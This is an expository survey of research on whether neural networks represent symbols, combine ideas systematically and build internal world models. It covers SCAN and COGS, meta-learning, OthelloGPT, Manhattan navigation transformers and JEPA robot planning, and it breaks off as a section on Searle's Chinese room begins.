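| Number of different tokens | 0% with 50 | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |
| Share of tokens that appear in only one role | Near 0% if all do | 98% if none do |

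The last row shows most clearly what the networks do without variables. When each token appeared only as an A or only as a B, the networks were almost always right on new prompts of the same kind, but the role swap had almost no effect on them. They seem to have learned which tokens were A's and which were B's. When the researchers reversed those assignments, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those with much larger vocabularies were unaffected. High accuracy on familiar kinds of prompts is poor evidence of symbols because a heuristic can also produce it.

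Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that might favour symbols. Even a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers with no attention, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Both designs also reached 100% for binding identifiers when trained on varied data. For these tasks, at least, the variety of the data matters more than the architecture, which mainly affects how fast the network learns.

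It is uncertain how far this extends. The perceptron handled only very short inputs of a fixed maximum length, and Li and Webb do not know how it implements the rule internally. The flip-rate test is also easy to pass. A single internal switch between "copy the first item" and "copy the second item" would be enough, and the switch would not have to combine with other symbols, as words do in a language of thought.

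The results weaken the claim that symbols have to be innate, since nobody built them into these networks. But the networks learned from patterns that people had generated with explicit rules, and language models learn from text written by people, who may think in symbols. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the structure in the network might depend on the structure in such data. Language models also receive orders of magnitude more language than children do, so a child might still need some innate structure.

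### Structure without inference?

Some philosophers doubt that language models use symbols to think. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if the models think at all, they probably think only by association, as when the thought of Paris brings France to mind. They cite a 2023 study by Gröndahl and colleagues as evidence that transformers do not bind variables, and an argument by Klein that language models represent structure without using structured representations.

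Their main argument is about how we can change a transition from one thought to another. Someone who was sick after eating a fish dish may feel ill at the smell of it even after learning that poison was to blame. Reasons do not undo an association, but meeting the smell many times without the sickness, or pairing it with something pleasant, weakens the association. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that training a model on more text works in the first of these ways, that training it on human ratings works in the second, and that talking to a model does not amount to giving it reasons.

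The case of "fork moon" is hard to fit into this picture. The researchers picked the words at random, and two examples in the prompt determined which of them Llama3-70B produced, with no further training. An association between "fork" and "moon" could not do that. The interventions on Llama3-70B and GPT-OSS also count against any general claim that transformers cannot bind variables. But Gottlieb and colleagues also point out that, on one leading theory, a transition between structured thoughts is an inference only if their structure brings it about. These results only partly answer that point. Yang and colleagues traced such a process for one simple pattern. McCoy and colleagues describe the structure of GPT-OSS's representations and show, by editing them, that it affects the answer, but they do not explain the steps in between.

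The tasks are also narrow. A programmer could write a short symbolic program that solved any of the six GPT-OSS tasks perfectly, which is not true of summarising a letter or judging an excuse. Xu and colleagues similarly criticise earlier studies of symbolic mechanisms for using mostly simple or artificial tasks. Their own experiments, in which Llama-3.1 70B found words to match descriptions, suggest a messier mechanism. Removing the directions that the model relied on made the right word at least about 2.7 times less likely in the layers where this did the most harm, but performance did not collapse, apparently because the model had other, partly overlapping ways to reach the answer.

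### Eliminate, implement or approximate?

There are three main views of what such findings mean for theories of the mind. Eliminativists hold that these theories can do without symbols, which are at best sometimes useful for describing what a network does. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can succeed at symbolic tasks only by running a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's position, which they call limitivism and which holds that networks come close to being symbol systems but never fully become them.

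Eliminativism has become harder to defend for tasks like these. Engineers built the networks without symbols, yet a description in terms of roles and fillers correctly predicted what GPT-OSS would do after previously untried edits about nine times out of ten. An eliminativist can still reply that the strongest cases for the view were always matters such as irregular verbs and everyday judgments, where rules are imprecise, rather than sums or syllogisms. Nobody has yet tried DISCOVER on those less rule-bound cases.

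Choosing between the other two views is harder. McCoy and colleagues point out that a true symbol system would respond correctly to every edit, not 90% of them. But they estimated the role and filler vectors from data, and an imprecise edit could fail even in a perfect symbol system. Their other argument is better. The network that reconstructed complex sentences from GPT-OSS's full stops was right 71% of the time with the real vectors from the middle layer and 96% of the time with the equation's version of them, although it had trained only on the real ones. It had evidently learned a pattern that the real vectors follow imperfectly. But the vector at a full stop probably also holds information that the model needs for predicting the next sentence. That information would act as noise when a network reconstructs the words, even if the underlying symbols were exact.

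Explaining the deviations from symbolic processing would settle the matter. Calling the network a slightly faulty symbol system loses very little if they are only noise. But if they are useful, for instance because they let a word's meaning affect how the model applies a rule, a purely symbolic theory leaves out part of how the network works. The traces of particular words in Llama3-70B's variables could be either noise or useful.

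The answer may differ between networks, and even between stages of one network's training. Li and Webb's transformers with small vocabularies first solved the task from statistics about individual tokens, and the role swap hardly affected them. When training continued long after they had reached high accuracy, the flip rate rose sharply. An eliminativist would have described these networks well early in training, but not at the end.

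## Do neural networks combine ideas as systematically as people do?

Anyone who learns a new verb, "to dax", can understand "dax twice" straight away. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks would lack this ability unless they implemented a symbol system. Researchers test for it by withholding certain combinations of familiar parts from a network's training and then checking whether the network can handle them.

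### Withholding combinations from training

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that translate into sequences of actions. One of them is "jump around left after jump twice":

1. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP.
2. "Around left" means turning left and then doing the action, four times over, so "jump around left" means LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.
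3. "After" puts the second part first. The answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

Recurrent networks, an older design, read a command one word at a time. When they were tested on a random fifth of the commands, which had been withheld from training, the best network got 99.8% right. But when they were trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on longer ones, the best result was 20.8%.

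The networks did worst when "jump" appeared in training only by itself, while verbs such as "walk" and "run" appeared in every kind of command. The best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. In the same test with "turn left", it got about 90% right, probably because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left". Even in this test, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter command "jump right and turn left".

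SCAN has only 13 words, so Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, made a test that is closer to English. The network has to turn a sentence into a formula that expresses its meaning. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

\*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The numbers are word positions, counting from zero, and the asterisk marks "the". The formula describes an eating event (word 2) in which a hedgehog (word 1) ate the cake (word 4). In training, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject. The test includes sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", for which the network should produce hedgehog(x₄) and like.theme(x₂, x₄).

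Transformers and recurrent networks got 96–99% of new sentences right when the sentences were like those in training. They averaged 16–35% on combinations withheld from training, and scored almost zero when the sentence structure itself was new. For example, phrases like "on the table" had described only grammatical objects in training, but in the test sentence "The cake on the table burned", the phrase describes the subject. A transformer with five times as many weights did no better.

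### Why did the networks fail?

Some of the difficulty came from incidental details of how COGS writes its formulas, which *ReCOGS* (2023) found greatly affect the scores. For example, if "on the table" never describes a subject in training, the network never has to write the phrase's part of the formula first, or with a low word number. Adding filler words such as "um" and changing the word order raised accuracy on sentences where such phrases do describe the subject from 0% to 20.5%.

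Most of the remaining difficulty seems to come from a lack of variety. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, trained small transformers on versions of COGS with more and more kinds of noun phrase. They never showed the networks a subject with a phrase like "on the table", which was what they tested:

| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy |
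|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7% |
| Subjects like "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% |
| Objects like "a cat chasing a mouse" | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| Seven more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

Each row includes the additions above it. The extra tenses made little difference, as the researchers had predicted, because tenses do not make noun phrases more varied. The amount of data did not explain the improvement either, since adding 60% more sentences of the original kinds did not help. A network trained on many kinds of noun phrase in both positions apparently learns that any noun phrase can go in either. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports something similar for images. Vision models lost 27–95% of their accuracy on unseen combinations,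 and more varied training helped.

Some researchers think the original test was unfair. In 2019, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that a network can't be expected to put a kind of phrase in a position where it never appeared in training. Moisio and colleagues reply that people do this easily, for instance when they understand a sentence with a long, unfamiliar type of subject. Their results support the reply, because the networks eventually succeeded without seeing the tested structure. But people have heard an enormous variety of noun phrases, so the original COGS was still a harder test for a network than it would be for an adult.

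### Structured codes without systematic behaviour

These failures are puzzling because trained networks usually do seem to have systematic codes for roles and fillers, and we would expect a network with such a code to handle "The baby liked the hedgehog."

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training might organise only the combinations it includes. Their example is word2vec, which is just a learned table with a separate vector for each word. If "queen" never occurred in the training text, nothing would move its vector to the place that "king", "man" and "woman" imply.

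This is a thought experiment, and transformers are much more than tables, but the SCAN networks fit the explanation well. Lake and Baroni compared the networks' internal vectors using a measure that is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The nearest command to "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the nearest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had learned what "jump" meant without learning that it was the same sort of word as "run", so what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump".

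Interference between features may also contribute to failures. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) estimated how much the codes for the parts of a SCAN command overlap, and used the estimates to rank combinations by difficulty. The ranking predicted which commands a network would fail on better than chance, and did not require running the network on them.

### Practice at learning new words

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to train the missing skill directly. Meta-learning means training a network on many small learning tasks, so that it gets better at learning. Their version works like this:

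1. A computer invents a tiny language. Some of its words stand for colours, and others are functions, which repeat or rearrange the colours around them. The network never sees the rules.
2. The network receives 14 instructions with their answers, plus a new instruction without one.
3. It produces a row of colours, and backpropagation adjusts its weights.
4. The next task uses a different language, in which the words have new meanings. Over 100,000 such languages, it is useless to memorise what "dax" means. The network has to get better at working out meanings from examples.
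5. The researchers freeze the weights and test the network on a language that was not in its training.

They also gave one of these languages to 25 people. "Dax" meant red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" repeated the colour before it three times. "Blicket" alternated the colours on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green. "Kiki" swapped what came before and after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" meant blue, green, red, green.

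People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The network, a standard transformer with only 1.4 million weights, did so 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers according to their probabilities, and every time when they took its most probable answer. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

The researchers deliberately included human-like errors in the network's training, at about the rate people make them, so it is less impressive that the network also made some of the same mistakes as people.

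The method reduced a transformer's error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%. On COGS sentences that put a familiar word in a new position, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the network still got every item wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and on COGS's new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that meta-learning does not prepare a network for kinds of generalisation it has not practised.

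### Does the 2025 critique succeed?

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that the network is not systematic even on the kind of task it was trained for. They ran the published network ten times on every question in its test languages. In the three languages where it did worst, it answered 41%, 52% and 54% of the questions correctly.

In the language on which the network did worst, "gazzer" meant "three times" and "fep" meant "twice". Several examples showed what "gazzer" did, but "fep" appeared in only one, together with "gazzer". The network often treated "fep" as if it also meant "three times", which contradicts that example. In another language, it handled some instructions differently from others that had the same structure but different colours.

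Woydt and colleagues also suspect that the network relies on memory. Of the 200 test languages, 179 used three functions that had already occurred together in training, if we ignore which word names which function.

These results show that the network does not apply rules reliably, so anyone who took the 2023 study to show that it does would be wrong. They are weaker evidence against the study's main claim, that a network can be about as systematic as people are. Woydt and colleagues selected the languages the network handled worst and did not test people on them. People also got about a fifth of the answers wrong in the language they did learn. Judging by its file name, the network that Woydt and colleagues tested was the one trained to make human-like errors, although those errors did not include confusing "twice" with "three times".

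The objection about memory does not apply to the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni had excluded the language they gave to people from the network's training, even in versions with the words and colours switched. The network also has to infer from the examples which word names which function, so memorising the functions would not be enough.

But Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted to know why minds are systematic, not just whether a network could be. Lake and Baroni explain it by practice, which is a real alternative to built-in symbols. Their explanation is still incomplete, because a symbolic program generated the languages their network practiced on.

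### How systematic are people?

People's mistakes in the colour task followed patterns. About a quarter of them came from giving each word one colour, as if "fep" were the name of a colour. With "kiki", people often kept the colours in the order of the words instead of swapping them. The examples stayed on the screen throughout, so forgetting does not explain these errors. The researchers had also removed five people who failed attention checks.

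In a second experiment, 29 people guessed the meanings of instructions such as "fep fep" without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them gave one colour per word, in the same order as the words, and used a different colour for each distinct word. People seem to bring these expectations to a new language, and the expectations can override its rules.

Beliefs interfere with logic in a similar way. Griffiths and colleagues note that knowledge of the world distorts how both people and language models judge whether an argument is valid. For example, the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, because the same reasoning would show that cows are flowers. It is tempting to accept because its conclusion is true. A system that responded only to the form of the sentences would judge the arguments about roses and cows the same way.

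This matters because the classic argument for symbols starts from the claim that human thought is systematic. A strict symbol system explains perfect systematicity well, but it does not predict the particular errors people make. Defenders can reply, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did about long sentences, that people have the right rules and sometimes fail to apply them.

Lake and Baroni tested versions of this reply by measuring how well different models predicted people's answers in the colour task. Scores closer to zero are better. A symbolic model that applied the rules with random errors scored −538.8. When its errors followed the human patterns, it scored −357.2, almost the same as the network's −358.1. So the evidence counts against a strict symbol system, but not against symbols combined with habits that sometimes override them.

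The network predicted people's guesses in the second experiment much better than the symbolic model did, with a score of −693.1 compared with −1,008.5. But it had been trained on other participants' guesses, while the symbolic model relied only on the three expectations that the researchers built into it.

Networks can also resemble people in how they learn. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a meta-trained network, like people, generalised better to new combinations of colours and animals when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

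### Do networks now pass the tests for symbols?

Cognitive scientists used to treat three abilities as evidence that the human mind works by manipulating symbols: combining ideas, producing new sentences, and learning from a few examples. Griffiths and colleagues conclude from results like those above that these abilities alone are no longer enough to show this, because language models now have all three to a considerable degree. These models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, which probably did not appear in their training data. Even with GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 67% of generated sentences had a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training text.

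The argument is persuasive, but it does not show that people lack symbols. Some networks that pass these tests have developed symbol-like internal mechanisms, so passing may still require symbols of some kind. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that the case for symbols now needs either new behavioural evidence or a better understanding of how networks succeed.

They also point out that the successful networks learned from data that symbolic systems had produced, including language, computer code and mathematics. This fits their view that symbols describe the problem and networks describe how brains solve it. It is an open question whether a network could become this systematic without such data.

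Recent scores on the old tests are mixed. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two small language models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on SCAN and COGS. The models got 81–84% on COGS, far above the 2020 results, but only 12–23% on SCAN's longer sequences, about the same as the recurrent networks of 2017. Rewarding the models for complete correct answers, instead of training them to copy each token, usually raised scores by a few percentage points. Much of the gain came from ranking the right answer first, since the models trained by copying did about as well when allowed several attempts.

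We can infer little from these scores about the strongest models of late 2026, which can do research mathematics. Those models would also be hard to test fairly. The "jump" test works only if researchers control every sentence in the network's training data. A model trained on much of the internet has been exposed to "jump" in many combinations, and its training data may well include SCAN itself. The model could also write a short program to translate the commands, which would show skill with symbols but not whether the network generalises systematically without such a program.

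### The gap in data

Children become systematic with far less language than models do. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions. One trillion words is 10,000 to 100,000 times as much. Models trained on only as many words as a child learns from have much weaker language skills.

Young children can also generalise from very few examples. Kim and Linzen describe research in which children as young as 20 months could use a noun in a grammatical role they had not heard it in. Children just under three could use an invented verb in the passive after hearing it only in active sentences.

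The gap suggests that children start with helpful expectations that standard networks lack. These might include symbols, but they might also be expectations about objects, causes or other people. Children also see, touch and talk about the things that words refer to, so counting words understates how much information they receive.

Meta-learning can give a network useful expectations before it encounters a new language, and Griffiths and colleagues report that networks have learned simple artificial languages from a few examples this way. But it shifts much of the training to an earlier stage. The network in the colour task needed only 14 examples of a new language because it had already practised on 100,000 other languages, and no child has had practice like that. Evolution might have given children some of the equivalent preparation. Researchers have trained networks on realistic amounts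 of child-directed experience, including video from head-mounted cameras, but by 2025 these networks had not developed strong symbolic abilities.

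## Does a thinking machine need an inner model of the world?

Researchers disagree about whether inner representations take the form of sentences, maps or patterns of activity. Some reject the question because they think most intelligent behaviour needs no inner representation of the world. They especially doubt that it needs a world model, an inner structure that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions.

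### Robots without maps

Early mobile robots built a model of the room from camera images, planned a route through the model, and only then moved. By that time the room might have changed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) explains how he divided control among simple "activity producers" that all run at once, each with its own connection from the sensors to the motors. In one robot, the lowest layer steered away from nearby obstacles, a second made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. If someone stepped in front of it, the robot swerved, because the lowest layer responded to current sonar readings and not to a stored map.

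Another of his group's robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from desks. The part that found cans parked the robot in front of one but sent no signal to the arm that the can was within reach. The arm began to reach whenever the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something interrupted a light beam between its fingers.

Brooks rejected the traditional central model, with a symbol for each object in the world, but he did not reject every kind of inner state. A 2020 retrospective that shares his paper's title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later remark that people often criticised him for advocating no representation at all.

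### A steam engine and a chess master

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder offered a picture of how a mind might work without representations. A steam engine needs a governor to keep its speed constant. A computer could do the job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. James Watt's eighteenth-century governor has no such steps. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms, which swing outwards as it speeds up and close the valve through a lever. At a steady speed *ω*, an arm of length *l* settles at the angle *θ* where

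cos *θ* = *g* / (*l* *ω*²)

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. An arm half a metre long hangs at about 44° at 50 turns a minute and 60° at 60 turns.

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. The arms and the engine constantly change each other, and the formula relating angle to speed fails while the speed is changing, so he thought it better to describe both with one set of equations. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle is a representation because it varies with the speed and the valve uses it for that reason. Bechtel seems right, but the governor still has no world model, since nothing in it predicts what would happen if someone opened the valve.

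Hubert Dreyfus made a similar case about human skill. He argued that beginners follow rules, while experts see what to do without consulting rules or a model. He and his brother Stuart asked a chess master, Julio Kaplan, to play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. Kaplan still held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong players don't need much conscious calculation, but one player's games are weak evidence, and an inner model could work unconsciously.

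### The reply from symbols, and a better one

In 1993, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied to the situated action movement by arguing that Brooks's robots were symbol systems. They reasoned that a sonar reading produces an internal signal that stands for an obstacle, and the robot acts on that signal. Critics objected that under such a broad definition, a thermostat manipulates symbols too. Even if Vera and Simon were right, a signal for "obstacle ahead" is not a world model, because it predicts nothing.

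A stronger reply concerns things that are absent. A robot can look for a can on the desk, but someone deciding whether to buy insurance can't observe next winter's house fire, so something inside them has to stand in for it. In 1994, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called problems of this kind "representation-hungry". Müller (2007), however, in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, judged Brooks's approach promising even for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones.

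### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, tried to settle the matter with a proof. They made three main assumptions:

1. The world has a finite number of states, which the agent can fully observe. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change.
2. Goals are sequences of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth.
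3. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent.

Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. The theorem is that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. We give a robot a goal that it can meet either by having the door open at most *r* times in ten pushes or by having it open more than *r* times. Its first move must show which it is aiming for. The chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a perfect agent bets on "more than *r*" until *r* reaches 7, and then switches. Someone who knows nothing else about the door can conclude from the switch that a push works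 between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at 70, which narrows the range to between 69.4% and 70.4%. Repeating this for every state and action produces a complete world model without anyone looking inside the robot.

A less competent agent switches less precisely, but deeper goals compensate. If *δ* is 0.5 and *n* is 1,001, the error for the door is still at most 0.03. Richens and colleagues also tested an agent in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. It failed completely at some goals, which breaks the third assumption, but the average error of the recovered model fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random or observe only part of their world.

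If an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, however, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities, as Richens and colleagues proved. This result fits Brooks's robots and Watt's governor, which did well without world models because their tasks were so limited.

The theorem doesn't settle what format the model takes, or even whether the agent uses one. An enormous table listing the right move for every goal would satisfy the theorem, although nothing in the table would stand for a door. But the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes, so no physical machine could store the table for long goals. A real general agent would need to work out its choices from something more compact, such as a set of sentences, a map or a pattern of activity.

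### Boards inside a network

Researchers can also look for world models in networks that nobody designed to have them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer trained on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip their opponent's. The network learned to predict legal moves without receiving a board or the rules, yet probes can read the position of the discs from its activations.

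To test whether the network used this information, the researchers altered its activations to encode a different board. The predicted moves changed to fit the new board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) produced the same result with simpler edits along the directions its probes had found. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later work indicates that the network first updates its record of the board, then uses it to work out the legal moves.

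But the network may not rely on the board for anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave every Othello position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks further on a few examples. If a network relies on the board, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. A transformer trained on Othello gave such pairs matching labels 70% of the time, compared with 71% for one without that training. The Othello-trained networks tended to treat positions alike when they allowed the same next moves. Networks trained to write out the board often produced one with wrong squares but the right set of legal moves.

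### Getting lost in Manhattan

A network can predict well without a model of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, chooses a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

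They therefore designed stricter tests and tried them on transformers trained to give taxi directions in Manhattan. Each training example contained an origin, a destination and a series of turns, such as "north, north-east, east". Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and one network, trained on shortest routes, found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. But if two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, a network should allow the same continuations after both. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and one trained on random wanderings scored 0.50.

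The researchers also replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal ones, like a driver meeting roadworks. The table shows how often the networks still produced a valid route:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Finally, they drew the map that the second network's directions implied. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real street map.

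In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the network trained on random wanderings. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could locate the taxi from the activations at least 90% of the time it was there. They then edited the activations to shift the taxi's position on this map to another intersection, one move from its destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network output the correct move from the new intersection, which it never did without the edit. The network also had something like a compass pointing to the destination. When the researchers fixed it to north, the taxi headed roughly north.

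The network gave bad directions because it lost track of its location on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in superposition, so their codes overlap. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the code for another can become stronger. The network then produces a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the taxi's location. A map reconstructed from that turn has to include a street that doesn't exist. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

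Vafa's team considered a simpler version of this explanation. They added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's errors, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. But the errors Beckmann and colleagues found cluster in long, difficult rides rather than occurring at random. Intersections that allow the same turns also have similar codes, so many mix-ups do no harm.

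This is evidence of a good map in only one of the networks. In the network trained on shortest paths, just 12.7% of intersections passed the same decoding test, so its poor performance on detours probably does reflect a poor map. Shortest paths cover a narrow range of routes through the city, while random routes reach the same corner in many different ways.

### Kepler or Newton?

In a similar test, Vafa and Chang's team trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). Newton explained such orbits by a force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They got a different formula for each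 of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own vector, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training it had only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate a force.

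Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates with some noise added, and varied how many past positions each could use. Two are enough for Newton's method:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

In a network limited to two positions, probes could read the force, which supplies the acceleration, almost perfectly (R² = 0.999). In a network that could use 100 positions, they read the force less well (about 0.9) but could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse (0.998). The second network's method seems closer to that of Johannes Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits before anyone could explain them. This network also predicted more accurately over long periods.

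So a network that fails a test for Newton's laws may still have a sensible model of another kind. But these probes show only that the networks contained the information, not that they used it.

### Predicting in an abstract space

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued since 2022 that predicting words is not enough and that machines should learn world models directly, mainly from video and action. However, a network that has to predict every pixel must also predict irrelevant details. A robot crossing a street needs to anticipate the cars, but the network would also have to predict every leaf on the trees.

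In LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder *E* turns each observation *o* into a vector, and a predictor *P* estimates the next vector from the current one and an action *a*. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses a version whose training minimises, in slightly simplified form,

‖*P*(*E*(*o*ₖ), *a*ₖ) − *E*(*o*ₖ₊₁)‖² + *λR*(*E*)

The first term is the gap between the predicted vector and the one the encoder produces from the next observation. The encoder can ignore the leaves because the system never has to reconstruct them. But if *E* gave every observation the same vector, the prediction would be perfect but useless, a failure called collapse. The second term, *R*, prevents this, and *λ* sets its weight. In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, *R* pushes the vectors to spread out in a bell-shaped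 distribution. Other systems avoid collapse by using a pretrained encoder and keeping it fixed.

To plan, the system needs a picture of the goal:

1. It encodes the current view and the goal picture.
2. It generates many random sequences of actions and predicts the vector that each would lead to.
3. It keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, generates variations on them, and repeats.
4. The robot carries out the start of the best sequence, looks again and replans.

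Suppose the goal is (3, 1) and three sequences lead to (2, 1), (0, 3) and (3, 4). Adding up the differences gives distances of 1, 5 and 3, so the first sequence is best. Predicting vectors instead of pixels saves a lot of time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that one JEPA needed about 16 seconds to plan an action, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated images. But people can't read the predicted vectors.

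The largest test so far is from October 2026. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models with up to 8 billion weights on 6,692 hours of activity by 12 kinds of robot. Larger models predicted better, and a curve fitted to the small ones accurately forecast the errors of the largest. In simulation, no model could push an object towards a target until its training had used about 10²² calculations. The researchers then gave a real robot arm a single picture of the goal. For comparison, they tested π₀.₅, a model that produces movements from camera images and a written instruction:

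| Task | RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67% | 5% |
| Lift an object | 50% | 0% |
| Pick up an object and place it elsewhere | 27% | 53% |

The comparison is uneven because the two models received their goals in different forms and had different training. The researchers suspect that π₀.₅ did badly at lifting because the word "lift" was rare in its training data. Still, planning with an explicit world model was not better at every task, and each round of planning took several seconds. *LeWAM* (2026) combines the two approaches in a network that can either act immediately or use its world model to compare possible actions. Dreyfus could accept the immediate mode as a description of skill.

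### World models from text

Text is also an abstract description of the world, since a writer who describes crossing a street omits details such as the leaves. Language models can learn enough from text to predict the effects of actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes systems that use a language model to simulate the results of actions on web pages and use those simulations to plan. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to predict the outcomes of AI experiments from records of earlier ones. These are world models in the full sense because they predict the effects of actions, not just record the current state.

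Language models may have less coherent inner models of the world than their success suggests. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the score is little evidence about current ones. Web pages and experiments are also unusually easy to put into words, unlike the grip a robot needs to lift a wet glass.

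Developers can train a network to predict both text and abstract states. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks trained on random routes through Manhattan. One learned only to predict the next turn, while the other also learned to predict its own next inner state, much as a JEPA does. A probe was right 81.9% of the time when it used the first network's activations to identify the corner a turn would lead to, and 94.8% of the time when it used the second's.

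## Would a machine with the right representations understand anything?

A network can keep an accurate record of a game board or a street map and use it to choose moves, but people can still doubt that it understands anything. The philosopher John Searle gave this doubt its best-known form in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), a response to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale. The group's program answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story stormed out of a restaurant because his hamburger was burnt, the program could infer that he had not eaten it. Some researchers thought such a program literally understood the story.

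### The Chinese room

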